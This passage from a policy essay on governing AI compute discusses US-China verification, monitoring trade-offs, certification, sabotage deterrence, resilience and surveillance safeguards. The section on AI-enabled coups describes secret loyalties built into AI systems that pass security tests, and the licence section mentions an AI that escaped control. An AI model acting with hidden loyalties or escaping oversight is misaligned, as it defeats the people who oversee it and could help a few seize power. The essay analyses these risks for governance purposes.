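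The comparison works well for supply, since enriched uranium and advanced chips are both scarce, but an inspector can learn much more from a sample of uranium than from a chip. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, most nuclear power stations use fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and weapons usually use about 90 percent. The level of enrichment is therefore strong evidence of what the owner could do with the material, whereas an H100 chip is identical whether it trains a medical model or a cyberweapon.

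In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from the premise that the United States and China invest heavily in AI because it could amplify a state's power. NIPP, the think tank whose press published their article, has also published the objection that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. On this view, countries are competing over whole industries, including chip factories, skilled people and energy, and arms control has no tools for that kind of competition.

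Like the former export-control adviser's doubts, this objection is strong against rules about what people may use AI for, but weaker against limits on quantity, such as a cap on training compute. Uranium centrifuges are also general-purpose in a limited sense, since they can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Inspectors deal with this by measuring how enriched the uranium is, and a compute cap would work in much the same way.

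A compute limit would not stay useful for as long as a uranium limit. The uranium needed for a simple bomb has barely changed since 1945, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a model needs, so negotiators would have to keep revisiting the compute limit.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how civilian uses complicate arms control. In Daley's account of their work, two features matter: whether outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is embedded in ordinary industry. Missiles in fixed silos are relatively easy to distinguish and observe. Biotechnology is difficult on both counts, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, often in a building full of commercial secrets. This is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspectorate.

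AI falls somewhere between the two. A large cluster is easy to see, but it may switch from serving customers to running a military programme within the same day.

### A bargain between the United States and China

Daley describes an agreement that would cover only these two countries. Each would declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of compute, and would prohibit runs of that size unless they were declared and monitored. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A jointly governed office would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for access if the evidence suggested a violation.

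The agreement would give each country warning of what the other was building, without limiting the size of anyone's models. Daley thinks both countries might want this if neither expected a short lead to become lasting dominance. A government that thought it could win outright would be worse off giving its rival warning, and better inspection would not change its mind.

Daley accepts that a real version of the agreement would need help from other countries that host chips. Alibaba trains parts of its models in Singapore and Malaysia, so a rule about data centres in China would miss some of China's large training runs. The two governments could close much of this gap by applying the rule to companies based in their countries, wherever they train. Developers based in other countries would still be exempt. The agreement would also not cover abilities that come from better algorithms or from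 giving a model more compute after training.

These omissions matter less than they would under a cap, because the United States and China each mainly want to know what the other is doing. If a French company trained a large model without telling anyone, neither government would have broken its promise, and neither would have much reason to leave the agreement.

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on the details together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad aims into concrete, checkable claims. For example, "we develop AI responsibly" could become "this site used less than 10²⁵ FLOP for training in March". They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and consider how the US and China might develop tools that both trust. They warn that some methods are more mature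 than others and that workable arrangements need more research and testing.

The official talks are much less ambitious. Beijing announced the dialogue as an outcome of the May 2026 summit before Washington had issued any matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place in September as part of trade consultations. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to another round and an incident channel during President Xi's visit to the United States later that month. They then set the next round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from udn.

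US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, expected the dialogue to cover sharing test methods as well as the incident channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment considers ways to test for dangerous new abilities one of the most valuable things the countries could share. Experts could handle less sensitive exchanges in unofficial meetings.

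EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that ten days before the planned round of talks, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. These details matter because a message can go unread, as OpenAI's email to Australia did. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* suggests a coordinating group supported by officials, technical experts and industry representatives, with a joint review after each incident. For military matters, it suggests adapting existing defence channels.

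In November, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because an army could remove a human approval step from its software without moving any chips. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI at the same summit. Neither government has publicly accepted inspections, so the dialogue is better evidence for the prospects of incident reporting than for the prospects of a verified limit.

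### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Monitors who check the size of a training run may need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. They could use the same information to learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Daley draws here on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the access that reassures a rival can also show it what to attack.

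Better analysis of the data can make the problem worse. Suppose each government will sign only if monitoring gives it at least a 70 percent chance of detecting a large violation and exposes no more than five of its ten most important secrets. With some invented figures, the options might be:

| Access for monitors | With today's analysis | With better analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 40% detection, 1 secret exposed | 60% detection, 4 secrets exposed |
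| Medium | 60% detection, 3 secrets exposed | 75% detection, 6 secrets exposed |
| Wide | 80% detection, 5 secrets exposed | 90% detection, 9 secrets exposed |

With today's analysis, both governments could accept wide access. Better analysis improves detection at every level of access, but then no level is acceptable, because narrow access still detects too little and the other two now expose too much. Governments would also have to worry about what a rival might later extract, with better software, from data it had already stored.

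Domestic politics can raise the standard for detection. During the test-ban debates, experts realised that a country could, with difficulty, muffle an underground explosion by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. Opponents of the ban stressed that this was possible, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do without getting caught. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, with opponents treating every imaginable way to cheat as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. Meeting their demands would require more access, which would expose more secrets and create more opposition.

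Daley's main remedy is to design the monitoring so that the inspected country can check what the monitors collect, keep and pass on. The hashes and protected computers described earlier are attempts at this. He also wants joint tests of the equipment before governments commit to positions, and notes that scientists spent two decades on such tests for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He does not think either measure would remove the conflict completely.

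Some of this exposure would happen without a treaty, because intelligence agencies will use better software to analyse satellite images and stolen documents. But a treaty would add to it, which is a reason to ask for as little information as the aim allows. A worldwide system would also give more governments a chance to see or leak the data.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the body would check that the country's rules and enforcement met a common standard. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export AI chips to those countries.

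The proposal draws on existing bodies in aviation, shipping and finance. For example, the US aviation regulator can stop foreign airlines from adding flights to the United States if their home country's safety oversight falls below international standards. The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks treat business with those countries more cautiously.

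Countries face more pressure to join as membership grows. Suppose a country earns $50 billion a year from exports made with AI, and meeting the standard would cost it $5 billion. If certified countries buy 5 percent of those exports, the country risks only $2.5 billion in sales by staying out. At 40 percent, it risks $20 billion and has a strong reason to join. The system could therefore start with a group of large markets, but a few small countries could not enforce it.

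Members could offer benefits as well as make threats. The IAEA and OPCW help their members with peaceful uses of nuclear energy and chemistry, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that an AI agreement could similarly include sharing safe applications of the technology.

The main gap is that trade penalties only work on things people trade. Customs officers can stop a robot at a port, but they can't stop someone from downloading a free model, and they would struggle to prove that engineers had used an uncertified model to design an ordinary car. The proposal deliberately leaves out military AI, and a country can keep its certificate even if it fails to notice what one of its companies does. Shipping has a related problem, because owners can register their ships in countries with lenient rules. Ports respond by inspecting foreign ships, as the EU can still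 examine a model that another country has approved.

China might see certification as a Western club. When the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI in November 2026, a Chinese spokeswoman objected to "closed and exclusive" groups in the field, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). The threat of lost trade would also be less persuasive to China than to a small exporter, because China has a large domestic market and members depend on its goods. Still, certification seems well suited to commercial AI, because it would give foreign governments evidence about a country's oversight without their having to send inspectors into every company.

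### Many overlapping bodies

Thierer (2023) argues in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* that a global regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work. He thinks pauses are futile because many countries would refuse to give up abilities their adversaries were developing. He also worries that strict control would limit liberty, create hostility between countries and prevent inventions that could make people safer.

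He prefers polycentric governance, in which many bodies share the work and none is in charge. Governments, professional associations and international organisations would exchange information and develop informal rules, known as soft law. The internet works partly this way. Engineers in voluntary groups write many of its technical standards, and companies adopt them because their products have to work together.

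OpenAI said the German wiki case lacked a standard for reporting AI incidents. Writing one would be a good use of this approach, because developers could do it without waiting for a treaty. Several bodies can also catch one another's mistakes, as long as they don't all rely on the same company report.

Soft law is much weaker when a company or country gains by breaking it. A developer that ignores a limit on training gets a more powerful model, whereas an internet company that ignores a technical standard may end up with a product that does not work. Thierer's solution is for the United States to keep up with its adversaries' capabilities. That might protect American security, but it would do nothing to slow a race. He also says that soft law may be the only option in some cases, which is a fair defence if the alternative is a treaty that nobody will sign.

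### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think rival states can restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the AI data company Scale AI when they published their strategy. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let that rival gain lasting dominance or risk losing control of the AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

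The response would start with spying. A state could then secretly degrade a training run, hack a data centre's cooling system, or as a last resort destroy the building. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that defence would be impractical, because building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and spies or hackers could still get in. They believe these threats already restrain the leading powers, with or without a formal agreement.

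This arrangement needs to cover only projects that could threaten another great power, and each state does its own monitoring. It depends on deterrence, however, which secrecy can undermine. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are hard to predict even without sabotage, which gives an attacker cover. But if a failed run looks like bad luck, the victim won't learn that trying again is dangerous. To deter anyone, states have to make clear that they are willing to attack, and that raises the chance of a wider conflict.

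Mistakes could be disastrous. Suppose a state watches 20 large AI projects a year and has a 2 percent chance of mistaking each harmless one for a bid for dominance. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

or about one in three each year. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want clear warnings before any escalation, data centres far from cities, and inspections that help states distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand those inspections. Deterrence changes who enforces the limit, but it still depends on knowing what a rival is doing.

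The strategy also has little effect on terrorists, who may have no large data centre to threaten, or on accidents such as the Medicare intrusion. Against terrorists, it relies instead on tracking chips and protecting model weights. Its advantage is that it can work between governments that distrust each other too much to sign an agreement. It has some value for managing a crisis, but it would not be worth giving up a workable inspection agreement for.

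### Making society harder to harm

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments can keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands for long. They expect AI to change society over decades, much as electricity did, because people and organisations take time to adopt new tools. They recommend resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, over trying to stop capable models from spreading.

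They would put most defences where the harm happens. A request for a model to write a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a criminal, but an email service can look for other signs of fraud, and a bank can delay a suspicious payment. Software companies can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. These defences work against people as well as AI, and do not depend on which country trained the model.

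Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations can make society more fragile. Everyone may come to depend on those organisations' security, and a single leak could then defeat the policy. When models are widely available, more people can study the dangers and build defences. This argument is a serious challenge to worldwide auditing because it is a reason to doubt that governments should control development so tightly, even if they could.

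Building resilience doesn't require a treaty. Australia could have secured its Medicare portal without other countries' agreement, and this would have helped against human hackers too. But resilience takes money and skill that many public bodies lack, so a hospital in a poor country may stay vulnerable for years after a bank in a rich one has fixed the same flaw.

Resilience's greatest weakness is harm that leaves no chance to recover. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Vaccines and air filters could help against an engineered disease, but many people might die before these defences were ready. Resilience would help even less against a superintelligence that could defeat every defence. Narayanan and Kapoor think that scenario is much less plausible than those who warn of it do, and this disagreement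 explains most of the two sides' disagreement about policy.

### What partial coverage can achieve

Incident reporting and the mutual recognition of tests can work well with partial coverage. Two governments can start alone, and certification could let others join on similar terms. Resilience measures would have to deal with incidents nobody reported and open-weight models people have already downloaded.

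A cap on large training runs would need broader coverage, though not necessarily of every country. The United States, China, and the countries that make advanced chips or host large clusters would have to join. If only very large runs were dangerous, members could watch large sites elsewhere by satellite and restrict chip sales to countries that refused inspections. This would become less reliable as better algorithms allowed smaller clusters to do the same work, or as countries outside the arrangement learned to make their own chips. It might work for several years and then need many more members.

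Partial coverage cannot guarantee a permanent ban on superintelligence. Suppose the countries and hidden sites outside the agreement together had a 2 percent chance each year of building one. The chance that at least one would be built is about 18 percent over ten years and 45 percent over thirty. To keep the thirty-year figure below 6 percent, members would have to reduce the yearly chance to about 0.2 percent. The MIRI draft (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt dangerous development until it can proceed safely. If researchers could solve the safety problems in ten years, a coalition with gaps might delay superintelligence for long enough. If they needed many decades, or if even an 18 percent risk was unacceptable, the coalition would have to close nearly all the gaps.

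## Surveillance and concentrated political power

A coalition that closed nearly all the gaps in its coverage would know where most of the world's AI chips were, and might be able to switch them off. Critics fear that a government could turn such a system against its own citizens or other countries, and that nobody could then take it away. Their argument goes like this:

1. Compute becomes essential to economic and political life, because businesses, public services and election campaigns all come to depend on AI.
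2. A body that can see how people use compute, and can stop them, has power over everyone who depends on it.
3. Governments create such bodies to deal with an emergency, but emergency powers often outlast the emergency.
4. A later government could therefore use the system to keep itself in office, perhaps for good.

The remedy for one catastrophe could then cause another, in the form of authoritarian rule that never ends.

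Most people who want worldwide monitoring expect AI to become extremely powerful, so they can hardly dispute that compute will become essential. The rest of the argument depends on what the monitors can see and stop, and on whether the limits on their powers hold.

### Three versions of the warning

Thierer is responding to Bostrom, who argued that some future technologies might require near-total surveillance. Thierer thinks a system for catching dangerous research would have to watch scientists all the time, because good and bad uses of AI share most of their basic science. Researchers might avoid useful work for fear of losing trade secrets or attracting officials' attention. He expects such surveillance to enable "highly repressive state controls" on communication and movement. He also asks who would set up, pay for and run the system, since few leaders would let a UN body watch every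 scientific development in their countries.

He compares the idea to an American plan from the 1990s to give officials a way into encrypted devices. The plan's best-known product, the Clipper chip, failed. Few people bought it, and in 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access.

Some of Thierer's objections conflict. If no world body could build such a system, none could use it to oppress people, and the danger would come from national governments that built parts of it for themselves. He also wrote that people can do AI research on ordinary consumer hardware. That is true of some research, but training a leading model still takes thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors could watch data centres and leave most scientists alone. That would not be possible under a treaty that also restricted research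 into algorithms, as the MIRI draft would.

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok (2022) accepts for the sake of argument that some inventions could destroy civilisation, and asks whether a global surveillance state would make people safer. In Bostrom's most extreme example, everyone wears a device that records sound and video for an AI to check. Tabarrok replies that a government with this power would have to stay in office before it could protect anyone, so it would hunt down dissenters. He guesses that at least 15 percent of people would strongly resent and resist it. Killing that many people would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, so the government could cause the kind of disaster it was supposed to prevent.

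Tabarrok also argues that states caused the human-made disasters that came closest to this level. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's people, and he says the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 percent of Cambodia's. He concedes that some such disasters grew out of wars between states, which a world government might prevent.

Tabarrok also argues that many dangerous technologies have antidotes, such as cheap vaccines against an engineered disease. A state that directed all research could delay an antidote by mistake, and no independent researchers would be left to correct it. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replied that people can still sometimes be confident that steering a technology will do more good than harm. Tabarrok's case is strong against a state that records everyone, but inspectors who visited a few hundred data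 centres would have no police or recordings of the public.

The former export-control adviser thedavidsj makes the version of this argument that best fits AI oversight. Whoever ran strict controls on the world's compute would have great power, because the controls would be severe and compute is so important. The adviser thinks creating them is especially dangerous while democracies are weakening, because a leader would be more likely to use them to stay in power permanently. That might be worse than extinction if it brought vast suffering and a great loss of liberty. The adviser thinks such controls would probably create more risk than they removed.

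For example, suppose controls cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 percent to 4 percent but raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 2 percent to 5 percent. If the two outcomes are equally bad and never happen together, the total risk falls from 12 percent to 9 percent, so the controls are worth having. If the chance of tyranny rises to 10 percent instead, the total risk rises to 14 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the comparison has to include the risk of tyranny without controls, which the warnings above mostly leave out.

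### Locating, observing, reading and switching off

"Surveillance" covers several different powers over compute. A government might be able to locate chips, learn what kind of work they do, read their users' data, or switch them off.

A register of chip locations reveals a lot about companies but almost nothing about their customers. Monitoring what the chips are doing reveals more, such as when a company is training a large model, but the privacy-preserving checks described earlier could keep the contents of the computation hidden.

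Reading users' data is far more intrusive, and AI has made it cheap. Imagine that people have a billion conversations a day with AI models, each 2,000 tokens long. Somebody who read for eight hours a day might get through 80 of them, so reading them all would take about 12 million people. A model with 30 billion parameters would need

2 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 2,000 = 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations

for each conversation, so about 3,500 H100s could read the whole billion. Those chips would cost roughly $108 million at the 2025 price, which many governments could afford. Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, argue that AI already strengthens authoritarian governments through city-wide face recognition and the instant removal of social media posts.

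Being able to turn off an AI system gives an official power over its users, even if the official can't monitor them. An official could threaten to turn off a newspaper's AI without knowing how the newspaper used it. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would need a digital licence from a regulator and would slow down or stop when the licence expired. They warn that hackers, or an AI system that had escaped control, could use the same mechanism to disable important computers.

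The proposals differ a good deal in which of these powers they create:

| Proposal | Locate chips | Learn what they are doing | Read users' data | Switch them off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Yes, for exported chips | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | No | Partly, through developers' reports | Not its purpose | No, but the Commission can keep a model off the European market |
| Shavit's scheme | Yes | Yes | No, because only a trusted cluster handles the data | No |
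| MIRI draft | Yes | Yes | Not its purpose, but inspectors may check workloads | Yes |
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Possible for most AI use | Yes |

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, a detailed proposal for the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. The two countries would control the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and put them in data centres that both could audit, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A*. The plan would track 98.5 percent of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). Eventually, either country could halt the chips at any moment.

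The main privacy dispute is over optical taps on data-centre cables. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that these taps would give governments physical access, in readable form, to people's conversations with AI models. Plan A does include "zero data retention", under which AI companies don't store these conversations. However, the essay puts the limit on fully protected consumer use at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could run under weaker, probabilistic protection, and up to 100 billion with no protection.

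With the 400-billion-parameter model used in earlier examples, 100,000 H100s could produce at most about 4.3 trillion tokens a day. Shared among 8 billion people, that is about 540 tokens each, or around 400 words. Smaller models would increase this allowance, but anyone running a business or a political campaign with AI would probably exceed it.

One of Plan A's authors replies that the plan would still work reasonably well if far more AI use were private. This concession is important because it means a government could limit AI development without being able to read most of what people do with AI.

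### Where powers spread and where limits held

Critics expect a body with one of these powers to acquire the others. Some past systems did expand this way and others kept to their purpose, but the historical record can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because people remember the scandals better than the systems that stayed within their limits.

After the attacks of September 2001, the Patriot Act let the FBI demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. A secret court accepted that nearly all Americans' phone records were relevant, since any of them might matter. The public learned of this only in 2013, when the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked a court order. A federal watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, then found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the investigation.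 In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

The limits therefore failed for years and worked only after somebody broke the law to tell the public. A treaty body that reinterpreted "training run" in a secret annex could be just as hard to catch.

Promises to limit how data are used are weakest when the data already exist in a useful form. In 2020 Singapore's government said it would use data from its TraceTogether system only to trace coronavirus contacts. In January 2021 it disclosed that the police could also obtain the data and had done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police use to serious crimes. Germany's main coronavirus app kept contact records on people's phones, so the police had no central store to search.

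Governments can also set aside good laws in an emergency. The law kept American census answers confidential until 1942, when Congress suspended that protection for the war. The historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer found that in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

Banking offers the closest parallel to a switch on compute. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries the messages that banks use to arrange international payments. After September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained its records to look for terrorist financing. The EU required SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks in 2012 and several Russian banks in 2022. Many people support both decisions, but within about 20 years a technical service had become a source of intelligence and then a means of coercion. Banks could not easily leave, because almost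 everyone they dealt with used it too.

The United States has already widened its controls on AI chips. In October 2022 it restricted shipments of advanced chips to China. A year later it extended the rules to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. The licence rule of November 2026, which National Law Review and WilmerHale describe, extended them again to many data centres that rent chips to Chinese customers. Each extension closed a loophole in the original policy, which makes this different from police searching health data. But it shows how a rule about objects can turn into a rule about customers, because a government that wants the rule to work has to keep extending it to cover the people who get around it.

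The US government has also used export controls to shut down a model, in the Anthropic case mentioned earlier. ChinaTalk recounts that in June 2026 Anthropic took Claude Fable offline within a day of receiving a single letter. Alexander (2026) writes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the government allowed the model back once Anthropic had promised extra safeguards against hacking and terrorism. The government didn't need a remote switch in the chips, because a government can already shut down a service whose owner obeys its orders.

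But some limits do hold. German law forbids using motorway toll data on lorries for anything except the toll. Police could not use the data even to hunt a gunman who shot at vehicles on the motorways until 2013, so they installed their own number-plate cameras. The rule was strict and easy to understand, and anyone who broke it would have had trouble using the evidence in court.

Alexander's example is the regulation of medicines such as Xanax, an anxiety drug that can be addictive. American factories and pharmacies that handle it must register and accept inspections, much as chip factories and data centres would under Plan A. Doctors and patients find the system annoying, and there are sometimes shortages, but it has not led to general surveillance. He contrasts this with the ban on cocaine, which led to police raids without warning, street searches and sniffer dogs at airports.

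The comparison suggests that controls reach the most people when they can be broken in small, hidden ways. A chip factory is more like a pharmaceutical factory than a street dealer, so inspecting it should not require police to search the public. If dangerous AI training ever needed only a few ordinary computers, controlling it would be more like enforcing the ban on cocaine. The medicine system also counts against Alexander's side in one respect, because pharmacies record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can search.

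### Would AI concentrate power without any monitoring?

Supporters of monitoring reply that leaving AI alone would not leave power where it is now. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain how advanced AI could let a very small group seize control, even in an established democracy. A coup has always needed the help of many people, some of whom may refuse. AI could make them unnecessary in three ways:

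- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that were loyal only to the leader.
- Somebody inside an AI company could secretly build such loyalty into a system that the armed forces later bought, and the system might pass their security tests.
- A few people with sole access to the best AI could use it to plan strategy, hack opponents and design weapons far better than anyone else.

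Nobody has carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on AI becoming much more capable and reliable. But outsiders could help reduce each danger. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties and share powerful models with several institutions, and that governments oversee leading AI projects more closely. An inspector who could see how companies used their compute might notice if one reserved its best model for a few executives.

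The same report also supports the critics, because it lists heads of state among the people most likely to attempt a coup. Monitoring protects the public from a company's leaders only if the government receiving the information is trustworthy or other people receive it too. Public reports would therefore do more to prevent coups than secret ones.

The AI Futures Project says it designed Plan A partly to prevent a dictatorship. Alexander expects that without an agreement, one company would win the race and perhaps then share control with the most ambitious people in its government. The plan would let more companies and countries reach the same level of AI, and would make basic facts about training public. Alexander admits it is hard to say whether this would work. A less idealistic government could also adopt the parts that concentrate power without those that spread it.

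Alexander also thinks critics overlook how much surveillance already exists. Banks check payments for suspicious names. OpenAI banned a user's account for troubling posts about gun violence months before that person killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, and managers decided against it. Private companies can therefore already read what people write to AI models. This weakens the claim that Plan A would end an age of privacy, but it is a poor reason to give governments the same access.

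His simplest reply is that inspecting a data centre differs from inspecting a citizen. There are probably fewer than 1,500 large data centres in the world, and nobody lives in them. He seems to be right about inspections of chip locations and the size of training runs.

### The critics' answers

If most people used AI for work, medical advice and politics, even a few hundred data centres would hold more about them than a search of their homes could reveal. Critics of Plan A therefore object mainly to the taps on the cables, which a system that only counted chips would not need.

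A reader who commented on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a more general objection. For any plan that limits AI and protects the public from its rulers, there is a similar plan without the protection, which the governments carrying it out would prefer and choose. For example, China and the United States could agree to halt dangerous training and drop zero data retention, since neither would need it to check on the other.

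This is a good reason to doubt promises that serve only the public. But as one of Plan A's authors replies, governments could also abuse AI under every other proposed policy. A protection is more likely to last if at least one of the parties needs it. For example, the Chinese government would not want American inspectors reading Chinese officials' conversations, so it has reason to insist on hardware that reveals only totals. The same hardware would protect ordinary people too if it were installed in every data centre, although it would not stop a government from reading its own citizens' data by other means.

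The essay also criticises Plan A because it covers at length how each country could destroy the other's compute, but says very little about how they would settle a disagreement before that. In one scene, the two presidents bargain, make threats and shout at each other over a new training method until they agree to ban it. The essay compares this unfavourably with the World Trade Organization, whose members settle disputes by agreed procedures. But the organisation's appeals body stopped working in 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

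The missing procedure matters because a dangerous advance in AI may be hard to recognise. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a decision to switch off a rival's chips might rest on a judgement that experts dispute. A country that depended less on AI could also start a mutual shutdown to gain an advantage. Plan A argues that the arrangement would still be better than an unregulated race, and invites critics to propose better rules.

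Supporters describe the plan as "trustless", meaning neither side could cheat. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman replies that both sides would still have to trust the inspectors, the equipment, the initial count of chips and the people who judge disputes. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying.

Companies can sometimes refuse to help with surveillance, but a government with its own access would not have to ask them. In an interview with Persuasion, Dean Ball, who worked in the Trump administration, describes a Defense Department contract that allowed Claude to be used in classified work but restricted its use for mass domestic surveillance. Such a contract is a weak safeguard because the government can press for new terms, but someone outside the government still has to agree to them.

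### Safeguards and how they could fail

**Limits on scope.** Sastry and colleagues want compute rules to exclude small-scale computing and chips not designed for AI. In 2022, high-end AI chips for data centres were less than 1 percent of all advanced chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so nearly all computing would be exempt. They would impose controls in advance only to prevent harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards, and would review the rules at least once a year.

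This safeguard fails if dangerous training moves onto ordinary hardware. According to Alexander, training one leading model would currently take 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers, linked together. But if production of consumer hardware were on course to double, Plan A would put it under a cap-and-trade system or require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI. The plan therefore already provides for moving its own limit. A stronger limit would be a law that sets a minimum cluster size for the system's authority, which a legislature could lower only by a public vote. As the census case shows, a frightened legislature would still lower it.

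**Separating inspectors from enforcers.** An inspector who can also switch chips off can threaten to do so during every inspection. The IAEA's inspectors report to its board, and the UN Security Council decides on any international sanctions, so inspectors can't punish the violations they find.

The separation fails if governments control the inspectors in other ways. In the 1990s American intelligence agencies used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi government. The UN replaced that inspectorate in 1999 with one that employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments. An AI inspectorate would find it harder to hire its own staff, because many of the people with the right skills work for AI companies or intelligence agencies. The separation would also be hard to maintain if a forbidden run could finish in three days, because governments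 would want the inspectors' equipment to stop it automatically, with no human decision between the finding and the penalty.

**Consent from several parties.** Sastry and colleagues compare this to the locks on some nuclear weapons, which need more than one authorised person to open. The number of parties who must agree affects mistakes in both directions. In the table below, each party has an independent 10 percent chance of supporting a wrongful shut-off and an 80 percent chance of supporting a necessary one:

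| Who must agree | Chance of a wrongful shut-off | Chance of a necessary shut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two parties | 19% | 96% |
| Both of two parties | 1% | 64% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 90% |
| All three | 0.1% | 51% |

Plan A uses the rule in the top row because each country wants to be able to act if the other cheats. This rule gives the most protection against secret AI projects and the least against abuse. Requiring two votes out of three looks much better on these figures, but China and the United States would have to find a third party that neither could control. If the third party always voted with one of them, that country alone could decide to shut off the other's chips.

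Consent rules also protect countries better than people. Washington and Beijing might each let the other switch off a troublesome domestic company, and because both had consented, the rules would not prevent it.

An expiry date puts the burden on those who want to keep a power, because the power lapses unless somebody renews it. This has sometimes worked. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act lapsed in 2022, and the Patriot Act's power over business records lapsed in 2020, after Congress had renewed it several times. But every president since Carter has renewed the national emergency over Iran that he declared in 1979, which would end each year without a renewal.

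Renewal becomes routine when one person can sign off on it and nobody has to defend the decision. It would be harder to treat as a formality if each country's legislature had to vote on it and the system shut down automatically if any vote failed. This would also make the treaty less stable, since a rival might expect the treaty to collapse and start preparing in secret.

Under the digital licences that Sastry and colleagues describe, a chip stops working unless the regulator renews its licence, so the regulator can disable a critic's computers by not renewing their licences. If the regulator's authority expired instead unless it was renewed, the chips would keep running by default.

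**Courts and public reports.** Sastry and colleagues also recommend judicial review, protection for whistleblowers, internal watchdogs and regular public reports, if possible written into law. The phone-records programme had a court and reports, but neither was enough. The court heard only the government's side. The government reported making 212 applications for business records in 2012, but one order could cover all of a phone company's customers. A useful report on compute would therefore have to include the number of inspections, how many people's data each one touched, and how officials interpreted the rules.

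A global AI inspectorate could be beyond the reach of any court, because international organisations usually have immunity in national courts. US courts dismissed a lawsuit by Haitians who blamed UN peacekeepers for a cholera epidemic that killed thousands, ruling that the UN was immune. A university whose chips the inspectorate wrongly disabled might face the same obstacle, unless the inspectorate's founding treaty created a court that could quickly hear the case and order the chips turned back on.

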